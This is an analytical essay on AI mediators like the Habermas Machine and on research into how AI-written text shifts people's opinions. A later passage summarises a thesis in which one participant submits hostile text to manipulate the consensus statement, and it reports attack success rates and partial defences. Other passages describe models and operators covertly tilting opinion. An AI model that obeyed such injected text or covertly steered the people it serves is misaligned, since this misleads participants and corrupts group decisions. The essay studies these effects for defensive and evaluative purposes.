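A group split 4 to 1 can become unanimous because one person changes position or because the other four do. Group agreement rises to 100 either way, so the average rise of about eight points doesn't show who moved, or whether the direction came from the members' own reasons, the machine, or someone who had found a way to influence the machine.

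### Majorities grew, though the text made room for minorities

Tessler and colleagues tracked the initial majority and minority separately in discussions that began without unanimity, across the three main sets of Habermas Machine sessions. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Ratings also moved toward the majority's side. In the first set of sessions, the odds of a rating more favourable to that side were about 68 percent higher afterwards.

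The gap between the two sides matters more than it seems to, because random changes would favour the minority. In a group split 3 to 2, three people can leave the majority and only two can join it, so if everyone were equally likely to switch, the majority would lose members more often than it gained them. Something must therefore have pulled people towards the majority.

It doesn't seem to have been a text that ignored the minority. Tessler and colleagues placed opinions and statements on the embedding line they had used to measure compromise, which runs from a sentence against the proposition to a sentence in favour. They then calculated which mixture of the two sides' opinions best matched the statement's place on the line. In simplified form,

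$$p_{\text{statement}} \approx w \cdot p_{\text{minority}} + (1 - w) \cdot p_{\text{majority}}$$

where $w$ is the minority's weight. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29. In the revised statements, which took account of critiques, it rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to criticize it, and the revision then moves towards the critics.

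A weight of 0.36 is more than the minority's share of the group, but it leaves 0.64 for the majority. Suppose the minority's opinions are at 0.3 on the line and the majority's at 0.7. The first statement would be at about 0.58 and the revised one at about 0.56, which is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side of the middle. A majority member could move all the way to the revised statement without changing sides, while a minority member who moved four-fifths of the way would cross the middle. The majority can therefore gain members even when both sides move the same proportion of the distance to the statement.

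That explains why people changed sides, but not how the ratings changed. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards a text at 0.56, the group's average would have shifted slightly towards the minority, because it started at 0.58. Instead, the average rating shifted towards the majority. As far as the embedding line can be compared with the rating scale, minority members must have moved a larger fraction of the distance than majority members did.

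One possible reason is that the concessions persuaded the minority. In the example of the block of flats, the six-month trial and the rule about barking are for Marta's sake, and they would raise the minority's weight in the text. They might also persuade her to raise her rating of "The building should allow dogs" from 2 to 3. Her dog-loving neighbours have no comparable reason to move, since the text already gives them most of what they want. Another possibility is that minority members realised they were outnumbered and adjusted their positions.

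Tessler and colleagues tested a third explanation, that people drifted towards the majority because they had read more statements on its side. They found no relationship between the share of majority-leaning statements a group saw and its later movement towards the majority. The estimate was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, which gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.08 to 0.20. They conclude that any change came from the contents of the statements rather than exposure. The result is some evidence against a large exposure effect, but it is not evidence that the contents caused the change, because people who noticed that they were outnumbered would have produced the same result.

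Language models don't automatically give minority views fair weight. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing opinions from pools of 300 people per question and found that they systematically under-represented minority views. The scores came from a small model trained on people's judgments, and they correlated only moderately with those judgments (about 0.48). The groups were also far larger than the Habermas Machine's groups of five, so the difference in results could come from group size as well as from the machine's training. Participants' critiques can't fully explain the difference, because the machine's first statements already gave minorities their share of weight.

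### Nine questions put to every group

In most of their experiments, Tessler and colleagues gave different groups different questions, so they couldn't see whether groups tended to move the same way. The virtual citizens' assembly allowed that comparison because all its groups discussed the same nine questions. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such events, selected the 200 participants to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, heard no experts and had no fact-finding phase.

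Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine.

| Proposition | Agreed before | Agreed after | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
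| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |

Views on Brexit did not move. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the change in ratings could easily have been due to chance.

These analyses were exploratory. If no positions had really shifted and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 37 percent. The shifts on prisons and asylum are strong enough to hold up despite the number of tests, but the other three may not be.

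Separate groups might move in the same direction because the same reasons occur to people everywhere once they think about a question, which is roughly what Habermas hoped for. They might also do so because someone in most groups knows a relevant fact, such as how often former prisoners reoffend, and shares it. Or they might do so because the same machine wrote to all of them.

Something outside the discussions, such as that week's news, could also have moved everyone, and the assembly had no comparison group to rule this out. A human experiment summarized by J-PAL, a research centre that runs and collects randomized trials, shows a simple way to get one. Some participants discussed an airport first, while others started with revenue sharing between towns. Halfway through, researchers found that attitudes to revenue sharing had shifted dramatically among people who had discussed it and had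 not changed among those who hadn't yet done so. The assembly could have made a similar comparison by asking everyone about the third week's questions at the end of the first week.

Views on prison have also shifted after group discussion without AI. In April 1994, about 300 randomly chosen British people spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime in the first *deliberative poll*. Organizers of such a poll survey a representative sample before and after it hears from experts and talks in small groups. Kirby, writing in *The Independent*, which ran the poll with Channel 4, reported that the share who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?* (Hough and Park, 2002) reports that support for sending people to prison and for heavier sentences also fell after the event.

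British people have moved against prison after discussing it with no language model involved, so a shared model is less necessary to explain the assembly's largest shift. The comparison is loose, because participants in 1994 questioned experts and politicians, and whether prison works is a different question from whether to have fewer prisoners. The cause was hard to identify even without a language model. In *Considered Opinions*, their analysis of the 1994 poll, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell had to weigh how much of the change came from what participants learned and how much from the influence of their small groups.

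### Did the model supply the direction?

All five shifts were towards agreeing with the proposition. A machine that tended to write in favour of whatever a group was asked about could produce that pattern. A simple left-wing bias wouldn't explain all five, because one of them favoured national pride.

Tessler and colleagues tested for this with an "agree bias" score. For each group and question, they found the group's median opinion on the embedding line and counted the share of the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of it. If the machine was steering people, groups that saw more agree-leaning statements should have had more members who changed their view to agreement. The estimated slope was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent interval is

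$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.07 \approx -0.03 \text{ to } 0.25$$

If both quantities are shares, as the description suggests, a slope of 0.25, the top of the interval, means that going from no agree-leaning statements to all agree-leaning statements would bring over an extra 25 percent of the group. The test makes larger effects implausible, but it doesn't rule out effects big enough to matter here. Suppose all the statements on asylum leaned towards agreement when an unbiased machine would have produced half on each side. At the top of the interval, the excess would move about 12 percent of people, which is the size of the whole asylum shift. At the estimate, it would move about 5 or 6 percent, nearly half of the shift. The average lean of the statements on each question would show whether they leaned that far.

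The test is also so imprecise that if the true slope were 0.11, a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in three. In the body of the article, Tessler and colleagues write that the result "argues against" model bias as the cause. In the summary, they go further and write that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The data weakly support the first wording but not the second.

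More data would not fix everything, because the score depends only on which side of the median a statement falls. How far the statement is from the median and how convincing it is make no difference. For example, a statement about Marta's building could lean slightly against dogs but describe a lonely widower and his spaniel in one vivid sentence and the allergies in a flat subordinate clause. It would be scored as leaning against dogs, even though it might move readers in favour of them.

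The method also depends on differences between groups. If the machine made the better case for reducing the prison population in every group, the test would have little to detect. Yet a model shared across groups would be expected to have that same advantage in each one.

There is independent evidence that language models shift the stance of people's writing even when told not to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families draft or improve social media posts from human texts. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, then scored the stance of each text before and after. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic but atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. A model's own stated opinion predicted the direction and size of these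 shifts only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed positive views but moved other people's posts against it. An operator who vets a mediator by asking for its opinions could therefore misjudge how it will affect the opinions other people express.

These were edits to single posts by models that hadn't been trained as mediators, and automatic classifiers scored the stances. But writing for five people leaves more room for a tilt than polishing one person's post does. Because different model families tilted posts in similar ways, rerunning the assembly with another company's model and getting the same shifts would not rule out a tilt in the first model. We would learn more by deliberately reversing the tilt, as in the test for directed persuasion. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their measurements in a similar way, by adding ideological viewpoints to the models'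 instructions, and the tilt in the posts changed as expected.

Their mathematical model shows why a small lean can matter. They treat the AI as a function that pulls each opinion $x$ a little towards a neutral point $\nu$,

$$f(x) = m x + (1 - m)\nu$$

where $m$ is between 0 and 1, and a lower $m$ means a stronger pull. With $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.7$, an opinion of 0.5 reaches other people as 0.52. In a network where everyone starts at 0.5, sees others' views only through the AI and gives 20 percent weight to their own original opinion, repeated exchanges settle at about 0.56. The total shift is nearly three times the lean in a single message. Mediation that happens once for a group of five has little room for this build-up, but mediation that passes from group to group would have more.

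Parisi and colleagues found that AI facilitators steered live groups even though nobody had chosen a direction. In their charity experiments, the facilitators didn't significantly raise consensus, but they changed where the money went. Compared with having no facilitator, the share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with an AI that asked probing questions and 3.8 points lower with one that summarized. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities, but both differences had P values below 0.001. From the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the facilitators gave participants' unusual proposals extra weight by restating them. A mediator that presents one member's idea as the group's could do the same, and a measure of agreement wouldn't show it.

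### A yardstick from human deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether any influence AI models have on people's views resembles the influence of good discussion. It uses 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. 4,088 people in the United States gave their views on proposals from one topic, chatted with one of six AI models, and gave their views again. A quarter of them, chosen at random, chatted about travel instead.

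Talking to an AI about a proposal tended to raise support for it if deliberation had also raised support. The association was significant both for proposals on US politics (P = 0.02) and for those on how chatbots should behave (P = 0.01), which made up about half the list. People who had chatted about travel showed no such pattern, so rating the proposals twice doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some of them much more than others.

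Private conversations with an AI can evidently move average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll without bringing people closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's views had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls, but it rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The rise was statistically significant, though the difference from the travel group was not quite. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter people's existing views more than human opponents do, but they didn't test this.

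This kind of comparison can show that an AI influences people in the same direction as a process many people regard as fair. Critics with different politics can agree on the test without agreeing on which policies are right. The comparison can also identify proposals where the AI and the poll differ, so that someone can read the conversations to find out why. Hewitt and colleagues single out differences that happen to benefit the company that made the model.

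The benchmark can't show that the AI moved people by the same means as the polls. A chatbot might move people towards a carbon target with good evidence or with false claims, and the direction would match in both cases. Nor can the benchmark prove that the direction is right, because the organizers of a poll choose the briefing materials and the experts, and an AI with better information might rightly move people the other way. The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much, so the benchmark could not have been used to assess the assembly's shift on asylum even if British polls had been available.

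For the assembly, a match would not show whether deliberation or the model moved people. Language models learn from the same public arguments that experts and citizens use, so if a model supplied the arguments that moved people, the result could look just like deliberation. The match would make the model's influence seem more acceptable without ruling it out.

Hewitt and colleagues also warn against using the benchmark as a training target. A developer who rewarded a model for reproducing the polls' shifts would be deciding in advance what positions readers should end up holding, which would be directed persuasion even if the target came from a respectable source.

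### What an operator controls

Whoever runs a mediator makes several choices before participants write anything, starting with which question to ask. The assembly considered whether the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter. A group asked how the UK should decide asylum claims faster would write different opinions, and the machine would find different common ground in them. Making the later steps fair cannot correct for a slanted question, or for one that nobody was allowed to ask.

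In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues discuss how to build fairness into each part of the system, but an operator could also bias those same parts. Groups can vote only for the drafts they see. If none of the drafts in Marta's building kept the ban, she would rank the trial first, and the result would look like support from a former opponent. Tessler and colleagues propose that the drafts should, on average, reflect the group's range of opinion, which an outsider could check with the embedding measure.

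The predicted rankings depend on whose judgments trained the reward model. People over 65 were under-represented in the Habermas Machine's training sample, and language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. An operator could cause such errors through carelessness as easily as by design. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the rankings predicted for them so they can correct mistakes before the simulated vote.

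An operator can also steer the result through the choice of counting rule. In the earlier election among five residents, another equally respectable rule would have changed the winner from the trial to allowing dogs at once. An operator who saw the drafts before choosing the rule could often get the result they preferred and defend it. Tessler and colleagues call the aggregation rule a "transparent lever" and point out that it could deliberately amplify minorities. The rule is transparent only if the operator publishes it, and they must also commit to it before seeing the drafts for it to constrain them.

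Steering a deployed system may take very little work. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited a feature on X, the social network, that has the AI model Grok explain posts to readers. On abortion, Grok more often gave supportive context for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions to the model, which they could do because X had published how the feature worked. Users reading an explanation would have had no way to tell that the guideline had affected it.

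Participants' votes and critiques give them some protection, because they stop an operator from getting approval for a text the group dislikes. They offer little protection when several texts would be about equally popular and the operator picks one. In the charity experiments, participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money, so participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that nobody has steered them. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such systems.

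### What a participant can do

The follow-up also acknowledges that the Habermas Machine depends on people reporting their views sincerely. Participants had little reason to misreport their views in the experiments because no policy depended on the result. With real stakes, some people would exaggerate their views.

How a system combines views determines whether a member can gain by exaggerating. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives the standard case of a panel that averages its members' estimates. A member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise the average by reporting a higher number than they believe. If three people hold positions of 20, 50 and 80 and the third reports 100, the average rises from 50 to about 57, while the median stays at 50.

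Ranked voting limits such exaggeration but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose one of the two dog-lovers in the earlier election ranks allowing dogs first, the ban second and the trial third, despite preferring the trial to the ban. The ban now beats the trial by 3 to 2, the trial beats allowing dogs by 3 to 2, and allowing dogs beats the ban by 3 to 2, so the Schulze method returns a three-way tie. The dog-lover has swapped a certain trial for an equal chance of each outcome, including the ban. That is a good bet only for someone who values the trial less than half as much as full permission, and only someone who knew how the others would vote could plan it.

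Every reasonable ranked method has cases like this, but some are harder to exploit than others. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically against eight methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and with only partial information about the other ballots. The networks learned fairly easily to exploit the Borda count, which awards points by rank. They did worst overall against two methods that, like Schulze's, always elect a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head. The Habermas Machine uses Schulze's method, so its voting rule belongs to a family that is fairly hard to manipulate.

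The greater weakness is probably in the step before the vote, when participants influence the result through their written opinions. The machine's first statements weighted each side by its size, so they were close to the average of the members' opinions, and a member can shift an average by exaggerating. If a member of a five-person group wrote as though their view were at 0.1 on the embedding line when it was at 0.3, the statement might shift by about 0.04. That figure is a guess from a pattern fitted to presumably sincere opinions, and the machine may respond differently to extreme ones. All 16 drafts come from the same set of opinions, so a distortion in one opinion could affect every option on the ballot.

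In his thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) examines a more hostile case, in which one participant submits text meant to manipulate the model rather than giving an opinion. He used opinions from the Habermas Machine's public data but had off-the-shelf models write the consensus statements. He then looked at whether each statement agreed with the proposition, disagreed or was ambiguous, and compared the results with and without the hostile text.

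A single hostile participant often changed the result, especially when opinion was evenly divided. Texts written to produce agreement changed 79 percent of ambiguous statements to agreement, compared with 58 percent of statements that had originally expressed disagreement. Texts written to produce disagreement were less effective but showed the same pattern. All seven models were more vulnerable on ambiguous cases. This is a problem for mediation because evenly divided groups are the ones that most need a mediator.

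Defences helped only partly. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 57.9 percent of statements changed without protection. A filter that caught more than 99 percent of the hostile texts reduced this only to 47.7 percent, so many of the changes must have had another cause, such as the loss of one participant's entry or the model's unreliability at judging where a majority lies. Converting opinions into a structured summary brought the figure down to 41.6 percent. Training the model to count the stances before writing brought it to 20.2 percent, which fits the idea that poor counting was much of the problem. The full set of defences also changed about 15 percent of statements when there was no attack.

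These results don't show how the Habermas Machine itself would fare. Its models had special training, and its participants could notice a text that reversed their group's view. They would be less likely to notice a slight tilt when the group was evenly split to begin with.

For larger populations, both Gudiño-Rosero and Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. In Tessler and colleagues' example, 1,000 residents would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then look for agreement among clusters of tables, and finally among the clusters. A dishonest participant could directly distort only one of the 100 table statements. But the same model would write at every stage, giving any lean in the model or in its operator's instructions more chances to accumulate. With the mild pull in the earlier formula, an evenly balanced opinion of 0.5 would become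 0.52 after the first stage, 0.54 after the second and 0.55 after the third, unless the people reading the statements corrected it along the way.

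## Adopting opinions that a machine has put into words

Participants chose the group statement over their own paragraph in 66.6 percent of cases. They may have found better words for a view they already held, or they may have adopted a new view along with the words. The Habermas Machine experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Experiments on writing assistants, search summaries and groups that include AI agents offer some clues, though none involved a mediator.

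### Text written for one person

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied AI-written statements of individual rather than group opinions. They asked 1,501 UK adults for their opinions on three political propositions each, as a rating from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from one of these versions, and participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

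Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most edits were minor. In 63 percent of cases they preferred it to their own, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. A similar share preferred the group statement in mediation. The comparison is rough, but it suggests people may prefer a machine's text for reasons that have little to do with common ground.

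The AI text also misrepresented the writers. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The writers also seemed more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer. Perceived confidence rose by about 18 points for the writers who had sounded least sure and by under 3 for those who had already sounded very sure. If a mediator had the same effect, a neighbour with a slight preference for dogs would sound almost as certain as one who had campaigned for them for years.

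Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new set of writers that it tends to do so, the warning didn't reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference either. A pair of reward models, which picked the draft that seemed likely to distort the writer's stance least, cut the exaggeration by 55 percent, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9 to 48.8 percent.

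A mediator also uses a reward model to choose among drafts, but it selects for approval. This may make statements somewhat less accurate, if selecting for accuracy lowers approval. Needing a group's approval limits the inaccuracy, because a statement can't exaggerate both Marta's and the dog-lover's views without losing the approval of one of them. But the statement could easily sound more certain than anyone in the group is.

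In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI's paragraphs were also slightly more persuasive than the writers' own, moving readers 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's stance. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot, and close to zero where it had changed it little. The larger advantage may come partly from comparing the AI with worse human writing, rather than from distortion, because the AI changed weak paragraphs the most.

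These results concern the text that people accept as their own. The writers rated their agreement before the AI wrote anything, so the experiment can't show whether someone who approves a more confident paragraph becomes more confident.

### Opinions that people mistake for their own

People can defend an opinion simply because they believe they expressed it. Psychologists call the failure to notice a switched answer *choice blindness*. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for this failure in the kind of judgment used to train reward models. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses. On some trials, the next page showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. They missed 91 percent of the 200 switches, and some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected response.

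Similar tricks have worked on political opinions, which people tend to hold more strongly than a preference between two chatbot answers. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered people's answers to a political survey to place them in the opposite camp. People detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and according to Wu, these answers then shifted how people intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. People there were also less confident in altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

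A group statement that begins "We believe" also attributes an opinion to readers who may not hold it. But participants know it is the group's, and in the DeepMind experiments they saw it directly beneath their own written opinion. Wu's participants couldn't compare the two responses when the switch happened. Mediation should therefore cause far less confusion about who said what, at least until participants leave the page and have to remember which reasons were theirs.

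### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The experiments that come closest to showing a change of position use autocomplete. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

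People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with an assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The assistants shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations but the survey answers by only about 0.2, so anyone judging the effect on people's opinions from their posts would have overestimated it considerably.

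Most participants didn't think the suggestions were slanted. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent noticed that it was unbalanced, and about 20 percent thought it had influenced their argument. This is another reason not to rely on mediation surveys that ask people whether they felt pressure.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the researchers from the 2023 study ran a larger replication, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, and those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. In the other, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting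 rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with an assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group didn't move.

In the standardized testing experiment, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of the suggested words. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who refused them all were probably not easy to persuade. The team also gave some people the AI's arguments as a list to read before they wrote, which had a weaker effect than autocomplete. Reading a group statement is more like reading the list, so the half-point shift probably overstates how much a statement can change attitudes.

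Reading alone can influence people. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw search results with or without a slanted AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes closer to its stance, and the shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Like a group statement, a search summary is short and appears to condense what many people have written.

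Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify why attitudes changed. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had just written, or inferred their views from it. The suggested arguments may also have come to mind more easily when people answered the survey, which would best explain the shift in those who accepted none of the suggestions.

### Suggestions and the choice of topic

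Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied what happens as people write with AI suggestions. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People tended to stop working out what they thought when a suggestion appeared and start judging whether they agreed with it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the positives of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others argued against a suggestion and so ended up writing about a topic the AI had chosen.

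The session logs show the same pattern. A topic such as addiction or loneliness had about four times the odds of appearing in an essay if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. When Bhat and colleagues counted only the words that people typed themselves, the odds were still 65 percent higher. They caution that their work isn't strictly causal. The assistant builds on what someone has already typed, so a person who starts writing about loneliness will also see more suggestions about loneliness. But the 2023 experiment assigned the assistant's stance at random, and people with the critical assistant wrote more about harms, a difference that their own choice of topic can't explain.

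The Habermas Machine avoids most of this at the start, because participants write their opinions before they see any machine text. The risk is greater in the critique phase, when everyone responds to the same statement. If the draft for Marta's building covers barking and allergies, her neighbours will probably write about those, and the one who meant to ask who cleans the stairs may forget. The machine would then have influenced what the group discussed without changing anyone's position on dogs.

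### Groups that include machines

In these experiments, each person dealt with the AI alone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put AI agents into groups of 24 as ordinary members. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random and both partners described the same abstract shape. Each then saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Over time, groups tend to settle on a shared way of describing the shape.

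The researchers varied the share of agents and measured consensus by how similar the final descriptions were in meaning.

| Share of agents | Agents and people | Consensus strength | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 3 and 21 | about 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 8 and 16 | 0.534 | People |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | about 0.59 | People |
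| 75% | 18 and 6 | 0.725 | People |

A few agents seem to have helped people agree on a description in the people's own style. With more agents, people and agents favored different descriptions, and consensus weakened. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, consensus recovered, but in the agents' style. The groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those with many listed triangles and squares. The six people in the group with the most agents also agreed less with its final description than people did in the group with only three agents.

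In that last result, people moved towards wording that they liked less, whereas people in mediation mostly like the text they converge around. Chen and colleagues suggest that they were conforming to the group's norm. In a questionnaire, people were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, and more willing if it was close to the group's typical wording. Agents had an advantage in setting that norm because their descriptions were similar from the start and changed less from round to round.

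Judging by the numbers of people and agents in the movement analysis, each mixed condition appears to have had only one group of 24, so a quirk of that group could account for some of the pattern. Players also had a reason to match each other and lost nothing by calling a shape a rabbit, so opinions on asylum should be harder to change.

One model writes every statement that the participants read, so any habits in its wording reach all of them, much as the agents' similar habits did, even though a mediator isn't a member of the group and has no description of its own to defend. Revision may help, because a mediator that rewrites its statement after receiving critiques is more like the agents that the researchers told to take up more of their partners' wording. Those agents had less influence on the ideas in the final description relative to its vocabulary, and the group reached about as much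 consensus as before. Agents told to stick to their own wording weakened the consensus but gained more influence over its ideas.

### The cue that others agree

A group statement can also influence people just by suggesting that the others agree. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, some people went along with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. Attempts to repeat this with robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) cites one experiment that found no significant conformity to robots, one that did, and one in which children conformed while adults tended to resist.

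Sasaki and Inaba tested whether people would follow an AI that changes its mind. They had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that argued for healthier eating. In some conditions, a second AI joined as a fellow listener that was sceptical at first, then either was persuaded in the third turn or stayed unconvinced. Participants' acceptance of the argument rose sharply when the second AI was persuaded. Those who had first had a friendly chat with a second AI that was later persuaded changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those whose second AI stayed unconvinced.

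Most of that difference seems to come from the unconvinced listener, who reduced attitude change by 0.36 points compared with no listener. A convinced listener did not produce significantly more change than no listener, and without the friendly chat, the average change with a convinced listener was slightly lower. The experiment is therefore better evidence that visible dissent protects people from persuasion than that agreement persuades them. The attitude measure was also imperfect, because people first reported how they ate and later how they would like to eat, although this was the same in every condition.

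The result suggests that it matters whether a mediator's text mentions dissent. If the statement for Marta's building says that two residents remain opposed, a third who is unsure knows that they are not alone. "We believe the building should try a six-month trial" doesn't give them that support, even if the same two residents are still opposed. Both versions could get high endorsement, but the "We believe" version may put more pressure on people who are unsure. The studies of consensus conferences suggest that this pressure can sway people without any new arguments.

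People may also defer to the machine itself. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer on about 33 percent of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched. The AI gave no reasons and was biased. But participants believed it had been trained for a task with a correct answer, and people are less likely to believe that a question like the voting age has one. Habermas Machine participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, so some deference is possible. An experimenter could measure it by telling some readers that a person had written the same text.

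### How mediation differs

A mediator starts from opinions that people have already written in full, which should limit how far it misrepresents them. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the AI distorted readers' impressions by an average of about 10 points when it worked from only a rating or bullet points, and by 5 or 6 when it had the writer's whole paragraph. People who have written first can also compare the machine's version with their own. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete studies, told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. But a mediator must fit several paragraphs into one, so no participant can expect it to reproduce their view in full.

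The Habermas Machine also asks every participant for a critique. Requiring this probably helps, because people who could edit an AI's paragraph mostly left it alone. If part of autocomplete's effect comes from people persuading themselves as they write, writing a critique could also protect their positions, since arguing against a statement may make them surer that it is wrong. But a critique can also concede the main point. If Marta asks for a rule about dogs in the lift, for example, she has begun to plan for their presence. Comparing participants' positions right after the critique with those of people who only read the statement would show which effect is stronger.

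The most important difference is that nobody assigns the mediator a stance. Jakesch and colleagues gave their assistants strong opinions, and 86 percent of the complete sentences the assistants suggested took the intended side, so everyone with the same assistant was under pressure in the same direction. A group statement depends on what the group wrote, so the same tendency to move towards a text would bring a group's members closer together, while different groups could move in different directions.

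Having no stance may even make a mediator more persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Warnings about bias made no difference in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because people experience a suggestion as part of their own sentence rather than as an opponent's argument. A group statement comes from neither an opponent nor the reader, and people who rightly believe the mediator is neutral have less reason to be on their guard when they read it.

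## Whether agreement reached this way counts as deliberation

A mediator can be neutral between positions and still try to please the members of a group rather than argue with them. This distinction is central to the work of Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher after whom DeepMind named its machine. He developed this distinction in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), a two-volume work that began his mature thought, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*. Several critics who know his theory well doubt that the machine deserves the name.

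### Reasons and effects

In *communicative action*, people use language to understand one another and to coordinate what they do. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, explains that speakers in this mode implicitly claim that what they say is true, sincere, and right by norms the others could accept. A listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker then has to give reasons. In *strategic action*, people choose efficient means to an end they already have. An introduction to Habermas from Tufts University gives threats and payments as examples of using another person as an instrument.

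The same sentence can belong to either kind. Suppose a neighbour tells Marta that the residents' deposits would cover any damage by dogs. If he is trying to reach an understanding with her, she can ask whether the deposits really cover the hallways, and if they don't, he has to drop the point or find a better one. If he mentions deposits only because he has noticed that the topic calms her, he treats her question as just an obstacle.

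By this standard, the Habermas Machine's selection step looks strategic, because the quality of a draft's reasons affects the draft's score only if it affects readers' preferences.

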